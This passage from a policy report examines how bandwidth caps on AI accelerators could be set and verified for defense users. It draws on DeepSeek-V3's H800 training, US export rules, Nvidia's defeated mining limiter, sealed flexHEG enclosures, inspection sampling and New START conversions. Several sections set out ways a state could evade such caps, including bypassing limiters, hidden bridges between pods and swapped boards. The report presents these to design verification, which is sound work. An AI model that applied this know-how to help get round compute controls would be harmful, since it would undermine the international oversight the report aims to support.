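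The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so Nvidia could not have sold ordinary H100s with the links slowed by a setting that the customer could reverse. An agreement on defense computing would need similar wording.

These thresholds applied to each chip individually. They did not limit how many H800s a buyer could connect or how fast the network between servers could be, though a separate provision restricted chips meant for Chinese supercomputers.

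### What DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token, the total is 3.7 × 10^24. Either way, the training run was more than three times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and about a tenth the size of Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B.

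Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.79 million. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out all earlier research and test runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

Zhao and colleagues write that the network design could have supported 16,384 GPUs, but that DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Difficulty getting more chips may therefore have held DeepSeek back more than the slower links did.

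### How DeepSeek fitted the model to the links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. This saves computing; Llama 3.1 405B needs almost ten times as many operations per token.

The drawback is extra traffic, because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and tokens constantly had to travel to their experts and back. Sending the data took about as long as the computing, so the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

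DeepSeek's most direct response to the cap was to avoid tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the arithmetic of every layer and combine their results before continuing. Meta trained Llama this way on sets of eight chips, but Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. DeepSeek instead divided the layers among 16 groups of chips. To make the model fit without tensor parallelism, it saved memory by other means, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

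DeepSeek also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds small batches into the chain of layers from both ends. While a chip computes with one batch, it sends and receives data for another. This doesn't reduce the amount of data crossing the links, but most of the transfer time overlaps with computation.

In a third change, DeepSeek modified the model itself to restrict each token to experts in at most four servers. Each H800 could send data at 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink within its server, but at only 50 over the network to other servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips within that server. Without the four-server limit, a token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would have needed twice as many network transfers.

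DeepSeek wrote its own communication software to coordinate these transfers. It also converted tokens to 8-bit numbers before sending them to the experts, which halved that part of the traffic. It kept the returning results at 16 bits for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested a more compact format based on logarithms, which preserved accuracy well, but they did not use it because converting the data could add 50% to 100% to the communication work.

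### What the cap cost

DeepSeek published no comparison run on H100s, so the cost has to be estimated from the details of the run.

The H800 has 132 processing units. DeepSeek devoted 20 of them, or 15%, to communication, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Zhao and colleagues found that each batch took 19.9 seconds, and that the chips were idle for about 2.1 of those seconds, or 10%, while the chain of layers filled and emptied. If the bandwidth cap had caused both losses in full, it would have wasted about 24% of the chip time in pretraining, or roughly 640,000 chip-hours, worth $1.3 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

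The true figure is probably much lower, because most of the communication work came from sending tokens between servers, which H100s would also have had to do. Meta's H100s also had 400-gigabit network connections, although Zhao and colleagues present the eight 400-gigabit network cards in each DeepSeek server as compensation for the slower NVLink.

The slower NVLink even had spare capacity. According to DeepSeek, each token could have used 13 experts instead of eight without increasing communication overhead. Faster NVLink would therefore have done little to speed up traffic between experts in the model DeepSeek built.

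A comparison with Meta seems to support the same conclusion, though more weakly. DeepSeek's chips each performed between 385 and 432 trillion useful operations per second, depending on the counting method, and Meta's each performed about 400 trillion. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplication in the faster 8-bit format, while Meta used 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran further below their maximum speed than Meta's did. The published figures do not show how much of that gap was due to the links.

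This leaves out the engineers' time and any better design DeepSeek might have used if it had had H100s. Still, the direct loss of computing power from the bandwidth cap looks modest.

### Slow links between chips also slow inference

A cap on each chip's link bandwidth affects permitted work as well as training. To generate text for users, DeepSeek ran its model on groups of at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert on each GPU. This arrangement relies heavily on fast communication between GPUs.

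Zhao and colleagues calculated how link speed affects such a system. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token goes to nine experts. A token is represented by about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each when sent to the experts and two when returned. Each layer therefore transfers six megabytes, which takes 0.12 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. With two batches taking turns and 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, limiting a user to 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical maximum would be about 1,200.

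A pod avoids most of this problem because only its outside link is slow. But a 320-GPU group would not fit in a pod of 80 or 128 chips, so a ministry would have to put several experts on each chip.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth threshold

The Commerce Department replaced the thresholds after a year. Its Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of other chips offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones, a description that fits the H800. The Bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new thresholds do not include it.

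The new rule restricted any data-center chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, even if its links to other chips were slow. This measure is close to the old performance figure, and the H800 is rated at more than three times the limit.

The Bureau also introduced performance density, the performance figure divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each below the limit, into a system as powerful as a restricted chip. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more were restricted starting at a performance of only 1,600. Chips of lower density fell into a second tier, which exporters could ship if they notified the government and it did not object.

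The change stopped further sales of H800s but did not affect those already in China. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the Bureau announced the new thresholds. If an agreement set its first cap too loosely, the parties would also have to deal with hardware that defense users already owned. They could at least require those users to replace it at declared sites, which the Commerce Department could not do in China.

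### The H20 and the return of uncapped chips

Nvidia's next main chip for China, the H20, made the opposite trade-off. It has the full NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second but performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a sixth of the H100's speed. Its performance figure is 2,368, just below the second tier's threshold of 2,400.

The H20 computes slowly but suits inference because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100. That combination would also be attractive for an exempted pod. With 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, a pod could contain about 267 H20s or 40 H100s and stay below 10^24 operations in a year. The H20s would have 25.6 terabytes of memory in total, eight times as much as the H100s, but that memory would also help with secret joint training.

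The H20 does not limit the size of a cluster, because its fast links make many chips easy to combine. Seven H20s can do slightly more computing than one H100. A defense agreement that used these chips would still need to keep each pod's connection to the outside slow.

US policy on these sales has changed repeatedly. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the administration made it possible to sell the much stronger H200, which matches the H100's computing speed and has full-speed links and more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200.

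The H200 has no capability cap, so the government attached conditions to the sale. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, a US laboratory must test the chips on the way, and the seller must identify the users and prevent unauthorized remote access. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can enforce the conditions on use once the chips are in China. A defense exemption could not rely on those conditions, because they depend on knowing who uses the chips and for what.

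Few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Washington had by then licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

Part of the delay came from Beijing, which approved imports selectively while promoting Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-center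 computing products to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

### A mild cap on chips and a severe cap on pods

DeepSeek's success might seem to show that bandwidth caps do not work. But the H800's cap was extremely loose compared with the caps that researchers have proposed for pods:

| Link | Speed each way | Chips sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 450 GB/s | 1 |
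| H800, NVLink | 200 GB/s | 1 |
| H800, network to other servers | 50 GB/s | 1 |
| Cap proposed by Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 72 |
| Hard limit proposed by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | One pod |
| Cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | 128 |

A single H800's network connection was 400,000 times as fast as the link that Scher and Thiergart would allow for an entire pod. Its NVLink was 1.6 million times as fast.

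DeepSeek's adaptations would fall far short of closing that gap. Limiting each token to four servers and sending it as 8-bit numbers reduced traffic between servers by at most a factor of 2.7. Computing and sending data at the same time could at most have halved the time per batch. Together, these changes would give at most about a fivefold improvement.

If someone spread DeepSeek-V3's experts across several pods in the same way, training would move up to ten megabytes between pods for every token. At 125 kilobytes per second, each token would take up to about 80 seconds, and the training data had 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone trying to cheat would have to use low-communication training instead. DeepSeek-V3 provides no evidence about how well that works, because its servers exchanged data continuously.

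The run does provide evidence about pod size. At the same efficiency, a pod of 128 H800s with no outside link would take about 2.4 years to repeat DeepSeek's pretraining, if it had enough memory. A pod of 128 Rubin GPUs, which are almost nine times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, could do it in a little over three months.

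## Sealed accelerators and how inspectors would check them

The export rule that led to the H800 also applied to chips that a customer could reprogram to restore the faster links. Nvidia had recently seen customers quickly undo a similar limit on its gaming cards.

### A limiter that owners removed

In 2021 gamers were competing for scarce graphics cards with cryptocurrency miners, who use the cards to solve mathematical puzzles for coins. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's RTX 3060 would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, would detect the mining. Nvidia's head of communications said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's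 Ethereum mining limiter*.

The card went on sale on February 25. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports that a journalist had confirmed a way around the limit by March 15. Nvidia had published a driver for software developers that lacked the complete limiting code and let the card mine at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

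In May 2021 Nvidia introduced an improved limiter, called Lite Hash Rate, on most new cards in the series. In August a mining program raised the mining speed from 50% to about 70% of the unlimited rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). On May 7, 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored the full rate on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Later that month NiceHash reached 90% on the two models with the newest limiter, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA LHR version 3 anti-crypto algorithm for RTX 3050/3080 12GB*.

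Nvidia caused the first failure by mistake, and programmers caused the later ones by bypassing the limiter in software. None required opening a card. No inspector ever checked the cards, and one working method spread by download to every card with the same limiter.

The limiter also had to detect what the card was doing, which a slow cable does not need to do. Nvidia's separate mining cards had a simpler restriction, which was that they lacked display outputs. A download could not add them, and an inspector could see that they were missing.

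### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the programmable limits whose rules several parties would update together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a physically secure enclosure containing one or more accelerators, their memory and a small open-source computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt, record or block them.

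Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, which some data-center owners already replace with their own version. If it shared its encryption keys only with other members of a pod, the result would resemble RAND's fixed set, except that the checks would run outside the accelerator, where outsiders can examine them more easily.

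NVLink traffic does not pass through the network card, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting it would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. Sealing the whole rack with every NVLink cable inside would be simpler.

A defense ministry would probably want a much reduced version of the flexHEG. The full version's guarantee processor could read the accelerator's memory and certify how the owner trained a model. It could also block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update every three months or so, which raises the same objections as license keys that a rival controls. Without these features, the flexHEG would do little more than limit bandwidth from inside a sealed enclosure.

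### Tamper-evident or tamper-responding

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it. It can rely on seals, locks and cameras, and probably needs no battery.

A tamper-responding enclosure detects a break-in as it happens and erases its secret keys or destroys the accelerator, for example with a surge of voltage. In one version, a long conductor winds through the walls, and any hole changes the conductor's electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

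Petrie and Aarne also describe a mixture of the two. The enclosure derives a secret key from the electrical properties of its own wall, so cutting the wall destroys the key. The accelerator might still run, but it could no longer prove its identity to an inspector.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for catching a state that breaks the rules in secret. A tamper response is meant for a state that no longer cares about getting caught. A capped defense chip needs only tamper evidence, because inspectors would check it repeatedly. The ministry would also be unlikely to accept hardware that might destroy itself during a war after a false alarm or a nearby explosion.

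The disadvantage is weak protection against breakout. If a technician needed an hour to open and rewire one module, a hundred technicians working eight-hour days could convert 10,000 modules in less than two weeks. A tamper response might not stop them. Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers can probably defeat the best secure enclosures now available, though the cost per device is unknown.

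Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals, and Scher and colleagues estimate that more than 23,000 are in place at nuclear facilities. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War designs, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

Repairs may be a bigger everyday problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Every repair inside an enclosure would break a seal. The manufacturer could include spare accelerators, or inspectors could attend the repairs. Cooling is also difficult, because a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s gives off about 86 kilowatts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure, with a heat exchanger at the boundary.

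### How long development would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce a usable tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years. Designing a new open-source guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years. They expect the whole program to cost $10 million to $100 million. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware. If chipmakers had to build the system into new accelerators, it might take up to eight years to displace the older ones from frontier work.

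They hoped to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but funding has been near the bottom of their range. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader group of hardware mechanisms. A capped pod could do without most of the program, since it needs only a throttle and the enclosure, which is the smallest of the projects.

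### A visit to a secret site

MIRI proposes visits like those under the START nuclear treaty, in which inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering and audit security. At a secret site, a visit might go like this:

1. The ministry gives the inspectors a plan of the hall and a list of its modules, with an identification number for each.
2. Ministry staff cover everything the agreement does not concern, including screens, labels and other computers, as hosts do during treaty inspections at military bases. The inspectors leave their electronics outside, and escorts stay with them throughout.
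3. The inspectors count the modules and check their identities. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so each module uses a secret key to sign a random number that the inspectors supply.
4. They compare every seal with a photograph from the day of its installation.
5. With each pod disconnected, they trace the cables that leave it and test the boundary throttle.
6. They watch recordings from cameras that point only at the seals and cable exits. The recordings stay in the building.
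7. They draw lots for a few modules, which go to a joint laboratory for specialists from both sides to take apart.

Inspectors can do all of this without inspecting workloads, but it takes time. If a ministry had 100,000 accelerators in 1,250 pods and each seal took two minutes to check, inspectors would need about 42 hours of work to check one seal per pod, or more than 3,300 hours to check one per accelerator.

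Governments may resist even the smaller burden. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states will probably be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a lower priority. It says this could change as the risks become more pressing.

### Drawing lots before delivery

The last step of the visit is the hardest for the ministry to accept because some parts of an accelerator module may keep traces of secret work, even though its main memory loses its contents without power. The ministry could destroy those parts first, but they might be the ones the inspectors want to see.

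The two sides can avoid most of this problem by choosing the test units before delivery. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors examine a few randomly selected chips from the factory to confirm that they match the agreed design. Suppose a ministry needs 10,000 modules and the manufacturer makes 10,600. The inspectors and the ministry each draw 300 for their own tests. Both sides then watch as the remaining 10,000 are sealed and shipped, and after that the inspectors check those modules only from the outside.

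A manufacturer working for the ministry could not give good modules to the inspectors and altered ones to the ministry, because it would not know in advance which modules the inspectors would get. A rival that wanted to sabotage the ministry's modules would have the same problem. Neither side should control the draw alone. Each could write down a secret number, and the sum of the two could determine which modules go to the inspectors.

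Tests before delivery cannot reveal what the ministry does to a module later, so the seals and identity checks have to cover the rest of its service life. Inspectors could still occasionally ask for a used module, and specialists could examine it inside the secret site so that nothing left the building.

The amount of laboratory work depends on where the limit is. In RAND's fixed set, the limit is inside the chip, so specialists would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the agreed design. Semiconductor companies already do this to investigate faults. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on several copies in parallel or examining only the security circuits. If the limit is in the cables and the throttle, the laboratory mainly has to look for hidden transmitters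 and extra connections.

The laboratory could copy the security arrangements of the jointly guarded computer clusters that Baker and colleagues propose. One side would own and operate the equipment in the inner room, while the other would control the outer room, block radio signals and search people as they left.

### How many modules to check

If a share *f* of a large stock has been altered, and inspectors check *n* modules at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

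(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the accelerators are altered and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of missing every altered one is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The table assumes that each check destroys an accelerator worth $30,000, the price of an H100 that Baker and colleagues cite.

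| Share of modules altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of destroyed accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 5% | 59 | $1.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators worth $3 billion, 300 checks are affordable. But 300 are enough only if the laboratory recognizes every altered module it receives. If it recognized only half, inspectors would need about 600 checks.

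The inspectors can spread the work over several visits if the altered modules stay in place. If 1% of the modules are altered, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and three such visits raise the chance to 95%.

A more serious difficulty is that a cheat may need to alter far fewer than 1% of the modules, because a few chips can carry all the data that pods exchange in joint training. Suppose the same 100,000 accelerators, in 1,250 pods of 80, are H100s, and the ministry secretly links 125 pods by altering one module in each. At 40% utilization, the linked pods could perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in a year. Only 0.125% of the modules would be altered, and 300 random checks would have a 31% chance of finding one.

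Inspectors are more likely to find an illicit link if they sample whole pods. One pod in ten has such a link, so inspectors who fully checked the connections around 29 random pods would have a 95% chance of finding one. If the ministry linked only ten pods, enough for about 10^25 operations a year, they would have to check roughly 320 for the same chance. They should therefore check the connections around every pod, since this destroys nothing, and use random samples only for teardown.

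### What the owner would fear

Any seal, camera or throttle from a rival could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open designs, scan the devices, take some apart and physically limit what they can send. The Faraday cages in Scher and Thiergart's plan would block an inspector's transmitter as well as the owner's.

Sabotage is harder to rule out. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a flaw that disables accelerators on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly disrupted Iran's uranium centrifuges. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but this would not stop a timer, which needs no signal. A tamper-evident enclosure at least spares the ministry from installing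 a device meant to destroy its chips.

Using several suppliers helps only partly. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could vote on each decision, which would make it harder for one faulty device to lift the cap. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor might still sabotage the accelerator. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval. That makes secret sabotage harder for a company, but it is less of an obstacle for a government that can order the staff to keep quiet.

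Inspections would also reveal how much computing power the ministry has and where it is, giving the rival what amounts to a list of targets. Scher and Thiergart describe a cryptographic method that could limit how much is revealed. At the start, the ministry would give the inspectors an encrypted list of all its sites, and it could not change the list later. The inspectors would choose entries at random, and the ministry would decrypt only those. The rival would learn a site's location only when that site was chosen, though after enough visits it would know most of the locations.

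### What the inspector would fear

Inspectors would worry most about a bridge, meaning a hidden device or cable that joins pods the ministry has declared separate. It could run under a floor or through a wall. Baker and colleagues recommend a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors visit a facility during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. This would work for a new data center, but a ministry might want to use a decades-old building on a base.

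The ministry could also show inspectors one set of boards and use another between visits. The seals, cameras and secret keys should make this difficult. But if engineers extracted a module's key, an uncapped copy could pass the identity check, so inspectors could not rely on the keys alone.

Power measurements provide another check for extra chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s consume about 130 megawatts. A thousand hidden ones would add 1%, which normal variations or other computers in the building could easily hide. Continuous readings would also show the rival when analysts were busy. A short test during each visit, with every declared chip running at full load, would reveal much less about their work, but the ministry could switch off the hidden chips during the test.

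### Keeping the data center off the base

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers at sensitive military facilities, because inspectors there would be more likely to see secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, which would make the power measurements easier to interpret.

This separation barely reduces a capped pod's performance. The pod can use only a slow link to the outside anyway, so an ordinary encrypted line could connect it to analysts hundreds of kilometers away. This might suit intelligence agencies that process documents in offices, but perhaps not a wartime headquarters, since an enemy could cut the line or attack a lone building whose purpose and location it already knew.

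Computers on ships, aircraft and vehicles cannot stay at a separate site. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. Petrie and colleagues think it would be very difficult to prevent a military from swapping out a flexHEG chip in a drone once a conflict began. Many of these systems would probably fall below the draft agreement's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and those systems would not need to be sealed.

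## Bombers and submarine tubes converted under New START

For nine years, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under New START. They checked what bombers, submarines and missile silos could do, without learning the crews' targets. The treaty also let a government stop counting a weapon but keep it in service if it could no longer deliver nuclear arms. The United States removed 41 bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes from its total this way, but Russia never accepted that the changes went far enough.

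### What the treaty counted

New START took effect on February 5, 2011, and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits. The U.S. State Department (2025) lists these as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and nuclear bombers. A launcher could be a missile silo or a single tube on a submarine. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, because without it either side could have kept a large reserve of empty launchers.

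Inspectors checked the actual load of missiles by picking one at random and comparing its warheads with the number the host had declared. This would not have worked for bombers, which normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that negotiators therefore chose an arbitrary figure of one warhead per deployed bomber, however many it could carry. The treaty counted a bomber because of what it could do, as a capability cap would count a chip.

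The earlier START treaty of 1991 had made it expensive to remove a weapon from the count. For a submarine's missile tubes to stop counting, the owner had to cut the whole missile section out of the hull. New START let the owner disable individual tubes and keep using the rest. The owner could also devise its own procedure. It might have to demonstrate the result, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the other side had no right to reject the method. The protocol still required that the other side be able to confirm the result, but it did not specify what should happen if the other side was unconvinced.

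### What the United States changed

Russia described the changes to the B-52H bombers in a letter to American lawmakers in December 2018. According to TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons, along with its connection box, and fitted a plate to block the switch. They also took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. The aircraft could still fly conventional missions.

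Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* reports that the first of 30 operational bombers was ready in the summer of 2015 at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The other 11 were presumably in storage.

The Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and sealing the tubes. That left 280 tubes counted under the treaty. The Navy disabled 20 tubes in the last six months of the work, and the United States had completed its reductions by September 1, 2017, according to Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

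The treaty required the owner to exhibit a converted launcher next to an unconverted one, so that inspectors could learn the difference. By the end of 2015, Russian inspectors had examined the first converted B-52H. They also saw the sealed tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia.

Four other submarines, which the United States had already rebuilt to carry conventional cruise missiles, had stricter rules. Russia could inspect each of them once and then make up to six return visits in total, with no more than two to any one submarine, to confirm that nobody had changed the tubes back.

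### The dispute over reversibility

In February 2018 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty limit. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that it could not confirm the conversions, the Arms Control Association reported. In October the ministry added back the 56 converted tubes, the 41 converted bombers and four Air Force training silos, and concluded that the United States was 101 over the limit, according to TASS (2018).

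The December letter objected that the Air Force could quickly reinstall the parts missing from the converted bombers, and that Russia had no good way to confirm that the other 40 bombers had undergone the same changes as the one it had seen.

The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be permanent, and that regular inspections would let Russia check that they remained in place. It also offered a cabinet-level written declaration that it did not intend to restore the bombers, and a closer look at the steel plates sealing the tubes. Russia called the offers a step in the right direction but wanted more. In September 2019, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that Washington was avoiding a practical discussion of Russia's own proposals (Interfax, 2019).

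*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) concluded that the United States had chosen its method for converting the tubes in good faith, but would probably have raised the same objections in Russia's position. It suggested converting the 56 tubes again, using the method Russia had already accepted for the four cruise-missile submarines. It considered the bombers a less serious problem and would have let those conversions stand.

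The American reply depended on continued inspections, but both countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 without settling the dispute, but Russia refused to let inspections resume and called off a meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2022, as the Arms Control Association describes. On February 28, 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty. It also stopped sending the required data, including notices of conversions.

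By July 2024 Ryabkov was saying the issue had "lost relevance", according to TASS's *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The main complaints in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) are about American hostility and missile defense, so the conversions probably did not end the treaty by themselves.

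### How long reversal would take

Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to restore the converted bombers' nuclear capability. In December 2024, Congress authorized the Air Force to restore it once New START was no longer in force, and the Nautilus Institute expected that the Air Force could do so "in relatively short order". After the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command said it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

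Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thought the wiring was probably still in place and that technicians could put the parts back without much difficulty. Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, expected the work to be expensive, which is compatible with Gunzinger's view. Russia seems to have been largely right that the bomber conversions were reversible, and the treaty did not limit how reversible they could be.

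The submarines would probably take longer, because each has to be in port for the work. The Navy disabled 20 tubes in six months, and at that pace restoring all 56 would take about 17 months. That was a peacetime schedule, so the Navy could presumably restore them faster if it needed to.

### Differences that satellites could see

SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty that the United States never ratified, had a stricter rule for aircraft. The treaty provided for no on-site inspections, so each country had to rely largely on satellites. Versions of an aircraft that counted differently under the treaty generally needed "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform the restricted mission. For example, a tanker based on a bomber might lack bomb-bay doors.

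The link to the mission matters because a label is easy to fake. New START had a rule of the weaker kind for trucks that had once launched missiles. An owner that kept using such a truck for something else had to paint its visible surfaces a different color or pattern. The truck could no longer launch a missile because the owner also had to cut off the mechanism that raised it.

The Air Force planned to cut the tail off each retired B-52G, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which would be visible and hard to undo. The changes to the B-52Hs were inside the aircraft. TWZ reports that nuclear-capable B-52Hs now have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, which makes them easy to recognize. But the antennas are separate from the switch and wiring that the Air Force removed, so their absence is weaker evidence than a missing tail.

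### How far the comparison holds

New START shows that rival militaries can let each other inspect working hardware at active bases. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and by February 2018 the two had carried out 252. Agreed rules limited where inspectors could go and what they could see, so a Russian officer could check that a switch had been removed from a B-52H without learning where the aircraft would fly next.

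A network limit would suit this kind of inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data centers that exceed an agreed networking limit among the violations inspectors might detect.

However, secrets may be harder to protect now than they were in 2011. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better AI analysis lets inspectors infer more from the same access. Photographs of a data hall's cooling pipes and power cables might therefore reveal more than the host intended.

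The two cases differ in scale. Analysts can count bombers on a runway in satellite images, and the United States had only 14 submarines to convert, but a ministry might have 100,000 accelerators inside ordinary-looking buildings. A limit in a chip's firmware also has no visible form, whereas a launch tube has to be large enough to hold a missile.

A small amount of cheating would also matter more with chips than with launchers. Restoring one launch tube adds one missile to a force of hundreds. The disputed 101 launchers and bombers were about 11% of the total that Russia calculated, and the treaty survived the disagreement for years. If the owner removed the caps from 11% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than three days at the speed Meta achieved with Llama. The owner could then restore the caps and still keep the trained model, whereas disabling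 a launch tube again removes the missile.

### A visible difference for a capped pod

To match the SALT II rule, a capped pod would need a visible feature that makes fast communication with other pods impossible. A serial number or colored case would not qualify, since an uncapped pod could have the same one. It would be much better to leave out the fast network connector, as Nvidia left display outputs off its mining cards.

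Possible caps differ widely in what an inspector could see and in how much work it would take to remove them:

| Form of the cap | What an inspector could see | What the owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware setting | Nothing | Change the software |
| Switch between a slow and a fast network | The position of the switch | Turn the switch |
| Sealed throttle on the outside cable | The throttle and its seal | Run a fast cable around it |
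| Servers without fast outside connectors | Missing connectors | Replace boards or rebuild the servers |

The sealed throttle resembles the B-52H conversion because the hardware it limits remains fully capable. Servers without fast connectors are more like a bomber without a tail, although replacing boards would be easier than rebuilding an aircraft. Inspectors would still have to check for added connectors and hidden radios, using the procedures for sealed accelerators.

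The last option would also rule out a temporary fast link for loading models, and raising the cap later would require new boards.

### A minimum time to remove the cap

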